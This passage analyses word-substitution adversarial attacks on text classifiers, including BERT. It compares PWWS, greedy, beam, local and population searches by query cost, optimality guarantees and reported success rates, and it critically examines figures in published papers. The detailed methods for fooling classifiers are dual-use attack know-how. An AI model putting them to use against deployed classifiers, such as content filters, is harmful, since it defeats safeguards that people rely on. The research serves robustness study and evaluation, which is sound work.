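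In a more realistic case, a 44-word news item with three substitutes per word, PWWS makes $1 + 44 + 132 = 177$ queries before its first swap and at most 221 in total. With the same number of substitutes per word, a 326-word film review, the average length in Ren and colleagues' IMDB data, requires 1,305 queries before the first swap and at most 1,631 in total. Real totals vary with the text, since words like "the" have no synonyms and some common verbs have dozens.

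PWWS therefore makes most of its classifier queries before it changes the text, and a text that is easy to attack saves very few of them. The algorithm, as Ren and colleagues write it, finishes the ranking even if a single swap has already changed the label. It also masks words that have no substitutes. Their saliencies affect only the softmax denominator, which is the same for every word, so an attacker could skip masking those words without changing the ranking.

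PWWS keeps the number of queries manageable by ranking the words only once. With $W$ words and up to $T$ substitutes for each, the number of queries grows in proportion to $WT$. Yoo and colleagues note that a greedy search that tries all remaining swaps again after each change needs on the order of $W^2T$ queries. For the news item, that search could take up to 2,970 queries if it had to swap every word.

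Very long texts still take a lot of computation to attack. TextAttack's *Search Methods API Reference* lists an option that restricts the ranking and the search to the first $N$ words of a text. With $N = 100$, attacking the 326-word review would take less than a third of the computation, but the attack couldn't change the wording of the reviewer's verdict if it came in the last paragraph.

### Rescoring the substitutes

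Two different algorithms are called PWWS. The original replaces a word with the substitute that did best on the unaltered text. Yoo and colleagues' version ranks the words in the same way but then discards the chosen substitutes. When it reaches a word, it tries all of that word's substitutes again on the text with the swaps made so far and keeps the best.

A substitute that initially satisfies Yoo and colleagues' similarity constraint may violate it after several other words have been replaced. The original PWWS has no such constraint.

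Rescoring can also capture interactions between words, but it does not improve the result in this example. The attack starts with "great", when the text is still "great film". It retries "fine" and "decent", gets the same scores of 0.70 and 0.75, and chooses "fine". It then tries "picture" and ends at 0.60, as the original did. Without stored outputs, this takes 9 queries, one more than before.

The attack fails here because of the order in which it replaces the words. If it had started with "film", the text would have been "great picture" when it came to "great". Rescoring would then have compared "fine picture" at 0.60 with "decent picture" at 0.40 and found the adversarial example. Rescoring only takes account of earlier swaps, so the first replacement is always chosen without regard to later ones. That choice can't be corrected afterwards, because TextAttack's PWWS recipe forbids changing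 the same word twice.

The extra cost is modest. In the worst case, the attack tries every substitute twice, for a total of

$$1 + n + 2\sum_{i=1}^{n} |L_i|.$$

For the 44-word news item this is 309 queries instead of 221, and the total still grows in proportion to $WT$.

TextAttack's ranking also differs from the original in a way that is easy to miss. Ren and colleagues multiply the softmax weight by the drop from the best substitute, while TextAttack multiplies it by that substitute's score, 1 minus the probability of the correct class. The two are related by

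$$1 - P(y_{\text{true}} \mid x_i^*) = \Delta P_i^* + \left[ 1 - P(y_{\text{true}} \mid x) \right],$$

where $x_i^*$ is the text with only $w_i$ replaced by its best substitute. The library therefore adds the same constant to every drop. It adds that constant to every saliency as well, but this has no effect, since the softmax weights depend only on the differences between saliencies.

Adding a constant to the drops brings their ratios closer to 1, which gives saliency more influence on the ranking. For example, if the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.60 and two words have drops of 0.20 and 0.05, the first drop is four times the second, and no difference in saliency can reverse their order in the original formula. TextAttack adds 0.40 to each drop, giving 0.60 and 0.45, and a saliency gap of 0.29 in favor of the second word is enough to reverse the order. When the classifier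 is nearly certain of the correct label, the constant is close to zero and the two rankings almost agree. In the example with "great" and "film", the scores become 0.165 and 0.090, so the order stays the same.

### The 2019 results

Besides the random and gradient attacks, Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with two other baselines that use WordNet. One chooses the best substitute for each word in reading order, and the other does the same in order of saliency. The first table gives accuracy under attack but omits the gradient attack, which did worse than PWWS on every network.

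| Dataset and network | No attack | Random | Reading order | Saliency only | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word-based CNN | 86.55% | 45.36% | 10.00% | 9.64% | 5.50% |
| IMDB, bidirectional LSTM | 84.86% | 37.79% | 3.57% | 3.93% | 2.00% |
| AG's News, letter-based CNN | 89.70% | 67.80% | 58.50% | 62.45% | 56.30% |
| AG's News, word-based CNN | 90.56% | 74.13% | 60.70% | 59.70% | 56.72% |
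| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 92.00% | 74.50% | 62.50% | 62.50% | 53.00% |
| Yahoo! Answers, word-based CNN | 96.01% | 82.09% | 69.15% | 66.67% | 57.71% |

PWWS reduced accuracy the most on all six networks. (The largest drop in the paper's table is 82.86 points, for the LSTM on IMDB, though the introduction gives 84.03%.) Most of the drop in accuracy comes from choosing good substitutes. On the IMDB CNN, replacing words in reading order left accuracy at 45.36% with random synonyms and 10.00% with the best synonym for each word.

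Ranking words by saliency was little better than replacing them in reading order. It left lower accuracy on three networks, higher accuracy on two and the same accuracy on one. PWWS did better than both, so the useful part of its ranking is probably the drop $\Delta P_i^*$. Ranking words by the drop alone would test this and save the $n$ masking queries, but Ren and colleagues did not include that attack among their baselines.

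Going by the figures, the attacks succeeded 94% and 98% of the time on the two IMDB networks, but only 37% to 42% of the time on the other four. Ren and colleagues observe that PWWS is less effective when there are more than two classes. With two classes, an attack succeeds once it pushes the correct class's probability below 50%, whereas with ten, the correct class can still rank first at a much lower probability if the others share the rest. IMDB reviews are also long, so there are more words to replace.

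The second table gives the share of words changed.

| Dataset and network | Random | Reading order | Saliency only | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word-based CNN | 22.01% | 15.06% | 14.38% | 3.81% |
| IMDB, bidirectional LSTM | 17.77% | 4.34% | 4.68% | 3.38% |
| AG's News, letter-based CNN | 27.43% | 26.46% | 21.94% | 18.93% |
| AG's News, word-based CNN | 22.22% | 20.28% | 20.21% | 16.76% |
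| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 40.86% | 37.14% | 39.75% | 35.10% |
| Yahoo! Answers, word-based CNN | 31.68% | 30.06% | 30.42% | 25.43% |

A good replacement order should above all reduce the number of swaps. On the IMDB CNN, PWWS changed 3.81% of the words, or about 12 in a review of average length, while the attack that replaced words in reading order changed about 49. The savings were much smaller on the other networks. On the Yahoo! Answers LSTM, PWWS changed roughly 38 words in a text of average length (108 words), or about 35%. Most readers would notice that many changes, and Liu and colleagues later allowed only 25%.

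If these averages include failed attacks, part of the difference comes from failure rates. A failed attack has swapped every word it can, so an attack that fails less often will also change a smaller share of words on average.

However, the gaps in the tables reflect more than the order in which the attacks replace words. If all the attacks fixed their substitutes on the unaltered text, the same word in the same review would always get the same substitute. But in the "1/10" review, the attack in reading order changed "small" to "humble", while the saliency attack changed it to "belittled". At least one of them must have chosen its substitutes on the partly altered text, as Yoo and colleagues' version of PWWS does. Choosing substitutes this way should have helped the baselines if it made any difference, so it doesn't explain why PWWS won.

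The number of texts is also uncertain. Ren and colleagues report generating 2,000 adversarial examples with each method, but 3.57%, 3.93% and 9.64% cannot be shares of 2,000 texts. For example, 71 texts would be 3.55% and 72 would be 3.60%. All three figures would fit a sample of 280. If the samples were that small, the gap of about two points between PWWS and reading order on the letter-based network could be due to chance, though the gaps of nine points or more on Yahoo! Answers probably could not.

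The attack looks weaker on the 100 altered reviews per IMDB network that Ren and colleagues used in their test with human readers. The CNN labelled 22% of its reviews correctly and the LSTM 12%, compared with 5.50% and 2.00% in the main results. The attack greatly reduced accuracy in both cases, but differences this large are unlikely to come from the choice of 100 reviews alone, and the paper does not explain them.

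Ren and colleagues also tested whether reviews altered to fool one CNN would fool three other networks. At first PWWS did slightly worse than the other attacks on two of the three, as one would expect from an attack that stops after so few swaps. When every attack had to change 10% of the words, the PWWS texts transferred best. Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that the ranking finds words that matter to classifiers in general. But the texts may equally have transferred because of the substitutes themselves. Replacing "1/10" with "7", for example, would surely work against any classifier trained on reviews that contain ratings.

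## How local search revises its substitutions

PWWS fails on "great film" because it permanently replaces "great" with "fine" before trying "picture" for "film". Local search also starts with "fine", but it can change that substitution later.

### Choosing a set of substitutes

Liu and colleagues treat the attack as the problem of choosing a set. Let $L_i$ again be the substitution set of the $i$-th word, and let $V$ contain all the substitutes for all the words. (A substitute that could go in two places counts as two members of $V$.) Every altered text corresponds to a set $S$ of chosen substitutes with at most one for each word, so the attacker wants

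$$\max_{S \subseteq V} f(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |S \cap L_i| \le 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

$f(S)$ is 1 minus the probability of the true class in an untargeted attack, and the probability of the chosen wrong class in a targeted attack. In the example, $V$ contains "fine", "decent" and "picture". The empty set represents the unaltered text, with $f = 0.10$, and {fine, picture} represents "fine picture", with $f = 0.40$.

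A rule that allows at most one member from each group is called a partition matroid constraint. Maximising a function under such a constraint is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, proved that finding the best attack is also NP-hard when the number of changed words is limited.

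### The three moves

Local search starts from the unaltered text and repeats one step. It queries the classifier on every valid text that it can reach by one of three moves:

- an insertion, which replaces an original word with a substitute;
- a deletion, which puts an original word back;
- an exchange, which removes one substitute and adds another.

It then makes the move that raises $f$ the most. It stops as soon as the label changes, or when no move raises $f$.

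The table follows the example, with the probability of the positive class after each text.

| Step | Current text | Insertions | Deletions | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | great film, 0.90 | fine film, 0.70; decent film, 0.75; great picture, 0.80 | – | – |
| 2 | fine film, 0.70 | fine picture, 0.60 | great film, 0.90 | decent film, 0.75; great picture, 0.80 |
| 3 | fine picture, 0.60 | – | great picture, 0.80; fine film, 0.70 | decent picture, 0.40 |

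In step 3, replacing "fine" with "decent" lowers the probability to 0.40 and changes the label. The search takes $1 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 11$ queries, including one for the unaltered text. Only six of the queried texts are distinct, so a program that stores earlier outputs needs six queries.

In general, step 2 repeats many texts because undoing or exchanging the first swap only produces texts that step 1 has already considered. Step 1 chose the best text with a single swap, so neither change can help. The earliest useful revision is in step 3, when local search can exchange the first swap. So if two insertions are enough to change the label, local search finds the same adversarial example as a search that only inserts, but may use more queries.

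Liu and colleagues show the two methods producing different results on a real text, the negative review that mentions "a poor script". Local search changed the label with three WordNet swaps: "poor" to "short", "bad" to "tough" and "pointless" to "superfluous". PWWS made the same three swaps but also changed "Mel Gibson" to "David Gibson" and "case" to "type". Local search either never made the two extra swaps or made them and then undid them. PWWS cannot undo a swap.

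### Other ways to avoid an early mistake

With insertions alone, local search becomes plain greedy search. On the example, it chooses "fine", then "picture", then has no words left to swap and fails after 5 queries. Liu and colleagues also tested this version, and it succeeded less often than full local search in every test.

Beam search with a width of 2 avoids the mistake because it keeps the two best texts after the first round, "fine film" and "decent film". In the second round it extends both and finds "decent picture", after 6 queries in total. It succeeds only because "decent film" ranked second. If "great" could also become "nice", with a probability of 0.72 for "nice film" and 0.65 for "nice picture", the beam would keep "fine film" and "nice film" and miss the adversarial example. Local search would still find it by reaching "fine picture" and then replacing "fine" with "decent".

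*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) uses beam search partly because greedy attacks can change more words than necessary. Its attack can remove words as well as replace them. It continues until it finds several texts that fool the classifier, then returns the one closest in meaning to the original.

A search can also return to an earlier text and extend that instead. In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) give the example of a review for which the best first swap lowers the probability of the correct class to 0.60 and the second-best lowers it to 0.65. Two adversarial examples exist, at 0.40 and 0.45, but both build on the second-best swap. Their best-first search keeps a list of every text it has scored and always extends the most promising one that it has not yet extended.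 When extending the text at 0.60 fails to produce an adversarial example, the search returns to the one at 0.65.

Starting from "great film", a basic version of best-first search would get stuck at "fine picture", return to "decent film" and replace "film" with "picture". Local search also reaches "decent picture", but by keeping "picture" and replacing "fine" with "decent". The difference matters more in a long text, where going back to an early swap discards all the later ones.

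Guo and colleagues, whose attack uses only the predicted label, also object that greedy attacks lock in each swap. Their attack starts from a text that already fools the classifier and proposes random synonyms for the changed words, any number of times. Unlike local search, it sometimes accepts a proposal that looks worse than the current text. Guo and colleagues use "local search" differently, to mean the greedy attacks that never revisit a word.

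Yoo and colleagues let every algorithm in their benchmark change each word at most once. Local search breaks this rule whenever it makes an exchange, so their results do not cover it.

### The number of queries

Suppose first that an exchange may only replace a substitute with another substitute for the same word. A word in its original form then has $|L_i|$ possible insertions. A word that the attack has already swapped has $|L_i| - 1$ possible exchanges and one possible deletion, which is also $|L_i|$ moves. Every step therefore takes exactly $|V|$ queries, however many swaps the text contains.

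For a 44-word news item with three substitutes per word, $|V| = 132$. A local search attack that succeeds after five insertions needs $1 + 5 \times 132 = 661$ queries. Greedy search with insertions alone needs 631 for the same five swaps because it skips the words it has already changed, so being able to revise adds only 30 queries. PWWS needs 182, and most of the extra computation compared with it comes from trying all the remaining words again after every swap.

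The number of steps is harder to limit. Liu and colleagues' published algorithm accepts any improvement, however small. Because $f$ rises at every step, the search can never return to an earlier text and must eventually stop. But Lee, Mirrokni and colleagues (2009) point out in *Non-monotone Submodular Maximization under Matroid and Knapsack Constraints* that a local search with the same three moves can take exponentially long.

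The usual remedy is to require a minimum gain. If every step must raise $f$ by at least $\varepsilon$, the search can take at most $1/\varepsilon$ steps, because $f$ lies between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues conclude that the total number of queries is $O(|V|/\varepsilon)$. For the news item with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this allows about 13,200 queries. A real attack would rarely come near that number, since its first few swaps usually gain far more than 0.01 each. However, the search may stop at a text that a single change could still make slightly more damaging.

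The algorithm as printed can need more than $|V|$ queries per step, because its exchange rule lets the attack remove the substitute for one word and add a substitute for a different word, provided the result is valid. (Step 2 above makes such an exchange, from "fine film" to "great picture". Without it, the example takes 10 queries.) The attack can exchange each of the $|S|$ current swaps for almost any member of $V$, so a step can need up to about $|S| \cdot |V|$ queries. The five-swap attack on the news item would need 1,891 queries instead of 661.

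Liu and colleagues probably ran the version that needs fewer queries, which exchanges a substitute only for another substitute for the same word. Their explanation of the moves for the sentence "I love this movie" lists only one exchange, which replaces "like" with "favor", another substitute for "love". In their comparison, local search also used only 6% to 42% more queries than greedy search, and exchanges between different words should have added more than that on the longer texts.

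Exchanges between words are most useful when the number of substitutions is strictly limited, because an attack that has reached the limit can still replace a weak substitution with a stronger one elsewhere. However, Liu and colleagues seem to apply their 25% limit only after the search.

### Local optimum and worst case

When local search stops without success, it has reached a local optimum, where no single permitted change would make the text more damaging to the model. The most damaging text may still be two or more changes away. The next table shows invented probabilities for a different classifier, with more substitutes for both words.

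| | film | picture | movie |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| fine | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| decent | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| good | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Each move leads to another cell in the same row or column, except for exchanges between different words, which do not help here. Local search goes from "great film" to "fine film" and then to "fine picture", which scores 0.60. Every other cell in that row and column scores higher, so the search stops with the label still positive. The lowest score is 0.30, for "decent movie", but every path there from "fine picture" passes through a cell that scores 0.65 or 0.62. A beam search of width 2 finds "decent movie" because it keeps "decent film" after the first round. Neither method is always better than the other.

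Before it stops, the printed algorithm compares $S$ with its complement, the set of all substitutes not in $S$, and returns the better of the two. If "good" were not in the table, the complement of {fine, picture} would be {decent, movie}, and this comparison would find the worst case by luck. Because "good" is in the table, the complement contains two substitutes for "great" and is not a possible text. Most real texts have at least one word with three or more substitutes, so the comparison rarely applies.

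It makes more sense for images. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) uses an earlier local search that makes some pixels slightly brighter and all the others slightly darker, so every set of pixels and its complement both give valid images.

Lee and colleagues make a different second attempt, in which they remove the members of the first solution from $V$ and search again. In the table, this removes "fine" and "picture". The second search moves to "decent film" at 0.75 and then to "decent movie" at 0.30. An attacker could do the same with roughly one more search, though Liu and colleagues do not try it.

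Greedy search and local search both make the worst available change at every step, so one could call them "iterative worst-case" searches. As the table shows, these changes do not necessarily lead to the worst text overall.

*SSCAE* (2024) uses the term loosely when it credits its "local greedy search" with worst-case perturbations. The method selects the $M$ most important words and the $N$ best substitutes for each, then tries all $N^M$ combinations. This finds the most damaging combination, but the worst case may use a word or substitute that the selection left out. With $M = 2$ and $N = 1$, the method would try only "fine picture" in the table above.

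Accuracy under attack therefore remains an upper bound on true robustness even when the search is thorough. Ivgi and Berant describe their result as an upper bound, although they attack each text with two algorithms, allow up to 2,000 queries, and count the classifier as robust on that text only if both attacks fail. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) also treats the results of its genetic algorithm as an upper bound, although that search maintains 60 texts over 40 rounds.

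### When swaps reinforce each other

How far a local optimum can fall short of the worst case depends on how the swaps interact. Most of the theory concerns functions with diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodular. A function $f$ is submodular if, for any sets $X \subseteq Y$ and any $e$ outside $Y$,

$$f(X \cup \{e\}) - f(X) \ge f(Y \cup \{e\}) - f(Y).$$

In other words, adding a substitute never helps more after other swaps than it did before them.

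The original "great film" example violates this. Adding "picture" to the unaltered text raises $f$ from 0.10 to 0.20, a gain of 0.10. Adding it after "decent" raises $f$ from 0.25 to 0.60, a gain of 0.35. After "fine" the gain is still 0.10, which is consistent with the definition. Greedy search fails on this example because "decent" and "picture" reinforce each other, and testing them separately doesn't reveal that.

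Lei and colleagues proved that the attacker's function is submodular for two simplified kinds of network, a convolutional network without dropout or softmax layers and a recurrent network whose hidden state is a single number. Ordinary classifiers do not meet these conditions because they use a softmax to produce their probabilities.

The proof also concerns a different function. Lei and colleagues define the value of a set of positions as the best score that any combination of substitutes at those positions can achieve. For the set of both positions in the example, that value is already 0.60, the score of "decent picture". Computing it exactly requires trying every combination, and the number of combinations multiplies with each added position. This function isn't submodular in the example either, because allowing changes to "film" adds 0.10 on its own but 0.30 once the attack may also change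 "great".

Liu and colleagues checked 100 texts each from AG's News, SST-2 and IMDB, with a different classifier for each dataset. Only one of the 300, an SST-2 sentence, had a submodular objective. Exact submodularity is therefore very rare, but the violations may still be small, because even a tiny one counts. In one real case they describe, adding "get" to a review gained 2.92 millionths in probability before "cinema" was added and 4.77 millionths after, a difference that violates submodularity but would hardly mislead a search.

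### What the guarantee covers

Liu and colleagues prove a theorem for any local optimum $S$, whether or not $f$ is submodular. Twice the score of $S$, plus the score of its complement, is at least the best possible score minus a correction for the lack of submodularity. If $C$ is the best valid set, a slightly simplified form is

$$2f(S) + f(V \setminus S) \ge f(C) + \xi\lambda.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the submodularity index, which measures how much two substitutes reinforce each other in the worst case. For each pair and starting set, we compute the sum of the two separate gains minus the gain from adding both, and $\lambda$ is the lowest of these differences. It is 0 for a submodular function and negative otherwise. In the original example, "decent" alone gains 0.15 and "picture" alone gains 0.10, but together they gain 0.50, so $\lambda = 0.25 - 0.50 = -0.25$.

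The factor $\xi$ grows quickly with the sizes of the sets. Suppose $S$ and $C$ each contain five swaps in the 44-word news item and have none in common. Then $\xi = 630$. If the best possible score is 0.98, the right-hand side falls to zero once $\lambda$ reaches about $-0.0016$, and the theorem then gives no guarantee.

For a submodular $f$, the correction is zero, and $2f(S) + f(V \setminus S) \ge f(C)$. So either $S$ or its complement $V \setminus S$ scores at least a third of the optimum, which is why the algorithm compares them at the end. Liu and colleagues improve the guarantee to one half when some word has at least three substitutes. The complement then contains at least two substitutes for the same word, so it is not a possible text. They give all such sets a score of 0, which leaves $2f(S) \ge f(C)$.

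However, the score of 0 contradicts the assumption that $f$ is submodular. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be substitutes for the same word. Adding $c$ to $\{a\}$ creates an impossible set, so the score drops from $f(\{a\})$ to 0. Adding $c$ to $\{a, b\}$ leaves the score at 0. The loss is smaller for the larger set, which violates diminishing returns. The two conditions for the guarantee of one half can therefore both hold only if $f(\{a\}) = 0$, which would require the classifier to be completely certain of the true class.

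The same convention weakens the general theorem. Starting from any valid set $A$ that contains $a$, adding $b$, $c$ or both lowers the value by the same amount, $f(A)$, so the index is at most $-f(A)$. If the best text swaps a word with three or more substitutes, the correction will normally cancel the whole bound. Liu and colleagues report a useful bound for one sentence whose search space they enumerated, so they may have computed the index over possible texts only. It is also unclear whether they used the convention when they checked the 300 texts. If they did, it could account for many of the failures, regardless of the classifiers.

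The bound of one half has a sound proof for a narrower class of functions. Lee and colleagues show that a local optimum reaches half the best score if $f$ is submodular and monotone, which means that adding a member never lowers $f$. Attacks don't satisfy monotonicity either, because some substitutes make the classifier more confident of the true class. For submodular functions that are not monotone, Lee and colleagues guarantee about a quarter of the best score, using the second search described above.

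Even a valid guarantee of reaching half the optimum would not ensure a successful attack. If the optimal score is 0.98, half of it is 0.49, so the true class may keep a probability of 0.51 and remain the predicted label, however many classes there are. Since $f$ cannot exceed 1, half the optimum is never more than 0.50, so this guarantee alone can never ensure that the label changes.

### The guarantee for greedy search

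A larger guaranteed fraction of the best score could ensure that the label changes. Liu and colleagues write that greedy search achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best score when $f$ is monotone and submodular. If the best score were 0.98, greedy search would score at least 0.619. The probability of the true class would then be at most 0.381, so a two-class classifier would change its label. On this account, greedy search would have a better guarantee than local search.

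But the 63% figure applies when the constraint is a limit on the total number of chosen members. Buchbinder and Feldman (2024) explain in *Deterministic Algorithm and Faster Algorithm for Submodular Maximization* that greedy search guarantees only one half under a partition matroid constraint, which Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey proved in 1978. Liu and colleagues' problem has a partition matroid constraint, so greedy search and local search have the same guarantee for monotone submodular functions.

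Allowing only one substitute per word can leave greedy search well below the best score. Suppose one word has the substitutes $a$ and $b$, another has only $c$, and the unaltered text scores 0. Alone, $a$ scores 0.41, while $b$ and $c$ score 0.40 each. Because $a$ already has all of $c$'s effect, $a$ and $c$ together still score 0.41, but $b$ and $c$ together score 0.80. Greedy search takes $a$ and can no longer take $b$, which replaces the same word, so it ends at 0.41. If the only rule were a limit of two substitutions in total, it could take $b$ next and reach 0.81.

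Local search also stops at 0.41. Adding $c$ to $a$ doesn't raise the score, and exchanging $a$ for $b$ lowers it to 0.40, because that exchange helps only when $c$ is present. If adding $c$ to $a$ raised the score by just 0.01, local search would keep $c$, then exchange $a$ for $b$ and reach 0.80, while greedy search would end at 0.42.

Filmus and Ward (2012), in *Monotone Submodular Maximization over a Matroid via Non-Oblivious Local Search*, raise the guarantee to $1 - 1/e$ by making the search maximise an auxiliary function instead of $f$. This function favours sets that would still score well if some members were removed, such as {b, c} in the example, where either member alone still scores 0.40. Buchbinder and Feldman come arbitrarily close to the same guarantee without random sampling. Both results require a monotone submodular $f$, so they do not carry over to real classifiers.

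For submodular functions that are not monotone, Liu and colleagues compare their guarantee for local search, one third of the best score, with an earlier guarantee for greedy search that shrinks as the number of words grows. For a 44-word text, the greedy guarantee is at most 1/44 of the best score. Local search has a much higher guarantee in this comparison, which covers only a kind of objective that they found in one text out of 300.

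## Success rates and query costs in controlled comparisons

Liu and colleagues took the program, classifiers and WordNet substitution sets that Ren and colleagues had published for PWWS and replaced only the search algorithm. Both searches therefore had the same texts and the same substitutes to work with. The table gives their success rates and the average number of queries per text. (The paper abbreviates PWWS's search as SBGS.)

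| Dataset and network | PWWS success | PWWS queries | Local search success | Local search queries | Extra queries per added point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word-based CNN | 82.84% | 153 | 85.62% | 599 | 160 |
| IMDB, bidirectional LSTM | 87.78% | 153 | 92.28% | 579 | 95 |
| AG's News, letter-based CNN | 74.33% | 75 | 82.62% | 165 | 11 |
| AG's News, word-based CNN | 81.49% | 75 | 87.54% | 173 | 16 |

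The last column divides the extra queries per text by the gain in percentage points. For the IMDB CNN, this is $(599 - 153)/(85.62 - 82.84) \approx 160$. One point is one text in a hundred, so local search uses about 16,000 extra queries in total for each additional review it successfully attacks. On the letter-based network, it needs about 1,100 for each additional news item.

Local search succeeded more often than PWWS on all four networks and reduced failures by 16% to 37%. Each additional success takes more queries on the reviews, partly because they are longer, which gives local search more substitutes to try at every step. PWWS also fails on fewer reviews, so local search has less room to improve.

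Liu and colleagues kept their usual limits of 10 to 100 words per text and 25% of words changed. They attacked every correctly classified test text within the length limit, more than 2,000 reviews and more than 6,700 news items per network, so the samples are large enough to rule out chance. The length limit leaves only about a tenth of the IMDB test reviews. Local search would need far more than 600 queries on a review of average length.

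The differences between the two searches are more reliable than the success rates themselves. Ren and colleagues' own figures for the word-based CNN on AG's News imply a success rate of 37% for PWWS, less than half of the 81.49% in the table. The length limit can't explain this discrepancy because it removes hardly any news items, and the cap on changed words can't explain it because a cap can only lower the rate. It is unclear whether the query averages include failed attacks.

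Local search changed slightly fewer words than PWWS on all four networks (5.26% against 5.93% on the IMDB CNN, for example), even though it succeeded on more texts, presumably including harder ones. Its altered texts were also somewhat more useful for training. When Liu and colleagues retrained an IMDB classifier on them, the success rate of PWWS fell by 8.68 points, compared with 7.40 after training on texts from PWWS itself. They call this classifier BERT, but its success rates before retraining match those of the CNN in the table exactly, so one of the labels is probably wrong.

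### Local search against other attacks

Liu and colleagues made the same kind of replacement in other published attacks. TextFooler ranks the words once, by deleting each one and measuring how much the classifier's confidence falls. It then replaces the words in that order, using the most damaging substitute for each. The substitutes come from counter-fitted vectors and must pass part-of-speech and similarity checks.

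Local search had a higher success rate than TextFooler's ranking on all six networks tested, by 4.7 to 14.4 percentage points, but needed four to six times as many queries. The largest gap was for BERT on MR, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews, where success rose from 78.59% with 128 queries to 92.94% with 614. The paper's summary of its gains over simple heuristics and the genetic algorithm gives a range of 2.78 to 9.04 points, which excludes this result.

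The other two attacks keep a population of altered texts, 60 in these tests, and improve it over at most 20 rounds. The genetic algorithm mixes words from pairs of texts, favouring high-scoring pairs, and then swaps a random word in each new text for its best substitute. In particle swarm optimisation, each text copies words from its own best earlier version and from the best text found so far across the population. Random swaps keep the texts from becoming too similar.

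The genetic algorithm took its substitutes from counter-fitted word vectors, and particle swarm took them from HowNet. Both methods involve chance, so the table shows their averages over ten runs.

| Original search, dataset and network | Original success | Original queries | Local search success | Local search queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic, IMDB, LSTM | 94.63% | 2,257 | 99.33% | 665 |
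| Genetic, SNLI, simple network | 33.77% | 2,989 | 42.81% | 128 |
| Particle swarm, IMDB, LSTM | 99.84% | 3,613 | 99.93% | 2,220 |
| Particle swarm, IMDB, BERT | 94.78% | 5,375 | 94.16% | 4,332 |
| Particle swarm, SST-2, LSTM | 93.71% | 1,269 | 94.07% | 295 |
| Particle swarm, SST-2, BERT | 89.40% | 1,642 | 89.57% | 344 |
| Particle swarm, SNLI, LSTM | 72.83% | 2,931 | 74.71% | 246 |
| Particle swarm, SNLI, BERT | 76.39% | 2,151 | 76.43% | 233 |

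Local search succeeds more often than the genetic algorithm and uses fewer queries. Particle swarm is about as successful as local search but needs more queries. Liu and colleagues write that local search cut the queries by an order of magnitude in six of these eight tests. This overstates the reduction, which was more than tenfold in two tests and about ninefold in a third. On IMDB with BERT, queries fell by only a fifth, and this was also the one test in which local search succeeded less often.

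Three volunteers read 100 altered SST-2 sentences from each method. Their majority vote matched the original label for 78% of the sentences from local search and 79% of those from particle swarm, compared with 87% of unaltered sentences. The choice of search algorithm seems to have made little difference to how often readers still gave altered sentences their original label.

### How much of the gain comes from revision

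Local search retries the remaining words after every swap and revises earlier swaps, while PWWS does neither. Plain greedy search retries the remaining words but does not revise earlier swaps, so comparing against it separates the effects of retrying and revising.

Liu and colleagues ran this comparison with HowNet substitutes on the six networks from the particle swarm tests. On five of them, greedy search came within 0.7 points of local search. The exception was BERT on IMDB, where greedy search reached 91.21% with 3,967 queries and local search 94.16% with 4,332. The average gap was 0.8 points. (For BERT on SST-2, this comparison gives local search 88.90% instead of the 89.57% in the table above. With the higher figure, the average gap would be 0.9.)

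The advantage over PWWS in the first table averaged 5.4 points. Most of it therefore probably comes from retrying the words, and a little from revision. This is an inference across two sets of experiments, because Liu and colleagues did not run greedy search with the WordNet sets they used for PWWS.

### The 2020 benchmark

Yoo and colleagues compared many more search algorithms. They noticed that papers proposing a new search often changed the substitutes or constraints as well, so nobody could tell which change had raised the success rate. Their benchmark runs every algorithm in the same three search spaces:

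- counter-fitted vectors, with a minimum similarity between the two words and between the two texts;
- HowNet, with the same check on the texts but none on the words;
- WordNet, with a text similarity check based on the Universal Sentence Encoder.

All three also require the same part of speech and set the similarity thresholds at 0.9. The attacked models are BERT and an LSTM, and the datasets are Yelp, MR and SNLI. SNLI appears only with BERT, so the published results cover 15 combinations of model, dataset and search space.

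The next table shows attack success rates against BERT on Yelp and the average number of queries per successful attack. "Random order" goes through the words in random order but still chooses the best substitute for each.

| Search algorithm | Counter-fitted vectors | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9%, 61 | 72.3%, 279 | 53.9%, 118 |
| Ranking by masking | 33.2%, 187 | 92.3%, 344 | 55.3%, 232 |
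| PWWS | 35.3%, 259 | 95.1%, 1,300 | 58.2%, 395 |
| Greedy search | 39.5%, 810 | 93.2%, 3,668 | 63.2%, 1,480 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7%, 5,546 | 95.6%, 19,810 | 67.3%, 9,674 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6%, 5,098 | 89.3%, 11,015 | 62.1%, 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2%, 20,279 | 96.6%, 62,346 | 74.9%, 28,971 |

Beam search and particle swarm had the highest success rates overall. Across the 15 combinations, particle swarm's success rate was on average only 1.2 points higher than that of beam search with width 8, and it used more than six times as many queries. The genetic algorithm did poorly here too, beating that beam search in one combination and needing more queries in 11.

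Yoo and colleagues report that greedy search outperforms PWWS by 2.5% on average. This seems to be a relative difference, since the mean gap in their results is about 1.5 percentage points. PWWS succeeded more often in two combinations and tied in one. Greedy search's lead over PWWS is smaller than the lead local search had in Liu and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that Yoo and colleagues' version of PWWS rescores its substitutes as it goes.

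PWWS also needed more queries than greedy search in 8 of the 15 combinations, all involving the short texts of MR and SNLI. A single swap often changes the label of a sentence, and greedy search can then stop after its first round. PWWS ranks the words only once, but it has to finish that ranking first. With counter-fitted substitutes on SNLI, greedy search averaged 7 queries and PWWS 26, and both succeeded on 19.8% of texts.

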